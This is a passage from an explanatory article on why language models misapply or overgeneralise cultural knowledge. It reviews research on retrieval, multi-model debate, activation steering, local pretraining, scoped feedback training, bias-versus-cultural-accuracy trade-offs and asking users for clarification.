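| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0 | 56.4 | 44.0 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 32.0 | 36.4 |
| Saudi Arabia, Arabic | 61.4 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| Singapore, Tamil | 65.2 | 51.0 | 79.2 |
| Average of all 31 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 55.1 |

The averages are equal despite large differences in both directions. They don't show what retrieval contributed, because the organisers did not run GPT-5.2-chat without it.

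Another team, CultRAG, compared its system with and without retrieval. According to Ousidhoum and colleagues, retrieval improved results for under-represented cultures such as Japan's and Ethiopia's but sometimes worsened them for the United Kingdom and the United States. A model that can already answer questions about what British people eat for breakfast gains little from a passage on the subject, and an unrepresentative passage could lead it to a wrong answer. The team proposed retrieving passages only when the model's confidence is low. That could fail when a model overgeneralises, because its confidence in the default answer may be high.

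Retrieved documents also have their own biases. Li, Luo and colleagues study this in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* by looking at territorial disputes, using Wikipedia articles in 49 languages. They warn that retrieval can amplify such biases when a subject is culturally sensitive.

### Letting models debate

The debate system in the table, from the team K-NLPers, gave each question to a general model, a model for the continent, and a model for the country or a neighbouring culture. The models answered independently and revised their answers over several rounds before a final step chose among them. The system beat GPT-4.1 by 14 points in Singaporean Tamil and by almost as much in Irish, but lost by nearly 15 in Saudi Arabic. The specialised models seem to have helped where the general model was weak and made results worse where it was strong.

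Debate worked better on multiple-choice questions. The winning team, GUIR, had GPT-5-mini reason through each question, compared its answers across places to correct inconsistent ones, and had three copies of a model debate the remaining errors. This system beat GPT-4.1 alone by only about two points on the new questions and used several times as many model calls.

Debate is also particularly risky when a case is an exception. If two general models confirm the roses and only the Ukrainian model accounts for the custom, a majority vote would confirm the order. The final step therefore has to assess the models' reasons, which requires a judge that can recognise a good reason.

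### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering changes the model's hidden states while it writes, leaving its weights alone. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, wanted to find out whether pushing a model towards a language would also bring out knowledge of the culture. They ran 1,000 sentences in each language through a model and calculated

v = (average hidden state for the target language) − (average for all the other languages).

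While the model answered a question, the researchers added a vector v, scaled by β, to its hidden state h at one layer.

Steering with language vectors raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points for a single place. Elsewhere it lowered accuracy, and at most layers it made little difference. The best layer also depended on the task and the prompt. In Qwen2.5 72B, it was layer 2 or 3 for multiple choice and layer 7 or 8 for short answers, though the team had used layer 26 in the competition. Steering with random vectors had almost no effect, so the effect of the language vectors was specific to them, but it wasn't reliably useful.

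Using a language to stand for a culture has a more basic problem. Several Spanish-speaking countries shared one vector, which cannot help a model distinguish Ecuadorian culture from Spanish culture. Separate vectors built from texts about each country might do better.

### Training on local text

Further training changes a model's weights. The Swallow models allow a fairly clean test of its effects, because their developers continued Llama 3's pretraining with Japanese text. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) tested both the Llama 3 and Swallow models on questions about Japanese customs and on general knowledge questions in Japanese. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 33% on the customs questions.

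| Model | Customs: Llama 3 | Customs: Swallow | General: Llama 3 | General: Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 43.2 | 40.2 | 74.4 | 84.2 |
| 8B assistant | 39.5 | 38.3 | 80.4 | 89.7 |
| 70B base | 37.3 | 48.0 | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| 70B assistant | 52.6 | 51.2 | 92.3 | 93.7 |

The extra training on Japanese text improved general knowledge in all four cases but knowledge of Japanese customs in only one. In the other three, knowledge of customs fell slightly, though changes in prompt wording could account for some of those losses.

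Wedgwood and colleagues tested three other local models, for Arabic, Russian and Hindi. None was better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash at predicting local people's answers. Jais, the Arabic model, gave answers slightly further from those of local people when the prompt named their country and asked for a prediction. These models are small, so the comparison is weak evidence of how local text could affect a large one.

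Local training has worked well for grammar. In the Ukrainian study, a model with additional training on Ukrainian chose the correct vocative far more often than the average model. This may be because almost any Ukrainian novel contains vocatives, while few texts explain customs such as how many flowers to bring.

Developers can also change whose preferences they train on. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ratings inevitably reflect the raters' cultural backgrounds. Tao and colleagues speculate that such ratings helped make GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers more secular than GPT-3's.

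Recruiting raters from more countries would not be enough, because training for the highest average reward would still favour the majority's answer. Each rating has to stay linked to the situation it applies to, so that the model can learn when the minority's answer is better. More diverse raters would help most by noticing errors that other raters miss, such as accepting the free taxi ride in Tehran.

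### Keeping a correction in its place

A model can also overgeneralise a correction. For example, if a user tells an assistant, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," it might drop emojis from messages to the user's friends as well.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) developed a training method called C3PO to keep models from overgeneralising from feedback. In one example, the feedback is to answer specific Python questions with code only. GPT-4 writes requests to which this feedback applies, such as one for a basic queue in Python. It also writes similar requests to which the feedback doesn't apply, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The model being trained answers all of these, along with unrelated questions about subjects like the Haitian revolution. It then revises its answers to the relevant requests so that they follow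 the feedback.

Training minimises

L = L_prefer(relevant) + λ₁ L_keep(unrelated) + λ₂ L_keep(near misses).

L_prefer is low when the model favours its revised answers over its original ones, and L_keep is low when the model still gives its original answers. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves the old behaviour.

The researchers tried 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral 7B, a small and now old model. In the table, higher scores are better in the middle column, and lower scores are better in the last column.

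| Method | Follows feedback where relevant | Changes behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Same, with reasoning about relevance | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Preference training alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where the feedback was relevant, but it also changed many other answers, even though the prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where it fitted. C3PO greatly reduced these unwanted changes, but it also made the model follow relevant feedback somewhat less. Current models probably follow such instructions more selectively, so the exact scores matter less than the method.

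The gift shop could use the same approach. If it trained its model only on Ukrainian orders that need a warning, the model might start warning about every bouquet to Kyiv. The training data should therefore also include orders for eleven roses to Kyiv and twelve to Bristol, with an ordinary confirmation as the right answer. The shop would use the same minimal pairs for testing, so it must keep some of them out of training.

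### Can removing bias damage cultural knowledge?

Developers also train and prompt models to avoid stereotypes, which can make them ignore legitimate cultural evidence. Yamamoto and colleagues built a Japanese test for this, SOBACO, in which each item has two versions with the same question. In one example, Sato and Suzuki went to the same school, and the question is which of them has the higher position. In the first version, Sato stopped studying after high school and Suzuki graduated from a prestigious university. The right answer is "unknown", since education doesn't establish who ranks higher. In the second version, Suzuki bows deeply when Sato enters the meeting room, which in Japan is good evidence that Sato is senior.

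The measure of bias is

(stereotyped answers − answers that reverse the stereotype) / all valid answers.

The researchers tested ten models with four prompts intended to reduce bias. When bias fell, accuracy on the cultural questions tended to fall too, by as much as 75%. The rank correlation between the two changes was 0.61. Accuracy on general questions in Japanese mostly stayed about the same, so the prompts had not simply made the models less accurate overall.

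A fall of 75% would take even the most accurate model from 66.6% to about 17%, half the score expected from guessing. A model scoring that low must be systematically avoiding the right answer, most likely by choosing "unknown". That would be a clear case of overgeneralisation, because the rule "don't judge people by their background" suits the question about education but doesn't justify ignoring the bow.

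Training the largest Swallow assistant on an existing bias test had a similar effect. The training left out the subjects that SOBACO covers. It reduced both the assistant's bias and its accuracy on Japanese customs.

This trade-off may be avoidable. None of the prompts told the models that customs can be valid evidence, and doing so might preserve more of their accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model, had the highest cultural accuracy of the ten models and less bias than the others of its size. SOBACO has only 66 cultural templates, all about Japan, and the models date from early 2025 or before. A developer could reasonably reduce bias, but should test the model's cultural knowledge before and after.

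### Recognising when to ask

All these remedies assume that someone has identified the relevant culture and collected information about it. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that nobody can do this for every group, because cultures keep changing and people belong to many at once. They say models should instead recognise when a culture is unfamiliar and adapt.

The paper illustrates this with an octopus that secretly taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It has learned how two pairs of friends write to each other and can impersonate any of them. When a third pair arrives, the octopus could refuse to answer them, or imitate the friends it knows and soon sound wrong. It could also stop to learn at fixed intervals, which the paper compares to training models on curated cultural data. The best strategy is to notice that the new pair writes differently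 and keep the conversation going while it learns.

For a language model, this requires two abilities. It has to know that an answer varies between cultures, and it has to explain what it doesn't know and find out efficiently from the user. The paper's example is "Which side do people keep when driving?" About two thirds of countries drive on the right. A model that knows this should be uncertain until the user names a country, and then become much more certain. Entropy measures the uncertainty:

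H = −Σ p log₂ p.

With probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the entropy H is 0.92 bits. It should fall close to 0 once the user mentions Kenya, where people drive on the left.

Saha and colleagues tested whether naming a country made Llama 3.1 8B more certain of its answers, using 25 questions and five countries. Naming the United States or India made it more certain on only 48% of the questions, and naming Iran on 24%. The researchers present this as a demonstration, and the model is small and old. The measure is still useful because it can reveal a model that gives the right answer for Kenya but doesn't treat the question as one that needs a country.

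GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, also had trouble recognising what is specific to a culture. *What LLMs get wrong about culture — and how to fix them* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university where the three researchers work, describes a related experiment. The model had to find expressions in book reviews that readers from other cultures might not understand, such as "topper", an Indian word for the best student in a class. It found 65% of them, but only 49% of the expressions it marked were correct.

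*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can identify ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. Some of these questions leave out the region, as when someone asks when a television series starts without naming a country. Retrieved documents made answers considerably more accurate, but also made the models less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. For example, a model that retrieves an American television schedule might give the American date to a viewer in Australia, who may not realise that it is wrong. Developers who add retrieval should therefore check whether the model still asks useful questions.

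### Too few exceptions or too many?

Suppose a user in Manchester writes that her new manager, Yusuf, has invited her to dinner on Friday, and asks what to take. A model that allows for too few exceptions recommends a bottle of wine. Many hosts in Manchester would like one, but it would be awkward if Yusuf doesn't drink.

A model that allows for too many cultural distinctions might infer from Yusuf's name that he is a devout Muslim. It might then rule out wine, suggest halal sweets, and tell the user to take off her shoes and not to offer his wife a handshake. If Yusuf is single and collects Burgundy wine, nearly all of this advice is useless, and he might be offended to learn of it.

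In principle, a possible exception is worth mentioning if

p × h > c,

where p is the chance that it applies, h is the harm it would prevent and c is the cost of reading about it. Suppose an embarrassing gift is 20 times as bad as reading one needless sentence. The model should then mention any exception with a probability above 5%, and the chance that a host doesn't drink could easily exceed that. But if the model knows 40 customs that each have a 6% chance of mattering, the same rule would have it list all 40, and the user would stop reading. The cost of each warning rises with the number of warnings, so the model has to choose the few that matter most.

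The remedies would affect this answer differently. Telling the model that the user is in England might make it more confident about the wine, while a search for etiquette that included Yusuf's name might bring up pages about Muslim hosts. Training against stereotypes could stop the model from mentioning that some hosts don't drink, although this is true of hosts with any name. Asking the user whether Yusuf drinks would settle the question if she knew, but he is her new manager, so she may not.

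A good answer here is that chocolates without alcohol would suit almost any host, and that wine is fine if she knows he drinks. This takes two sentences and requires no assumption about his religion. The drawback is that a host who would have preferred the Burgundy may get chocolates.
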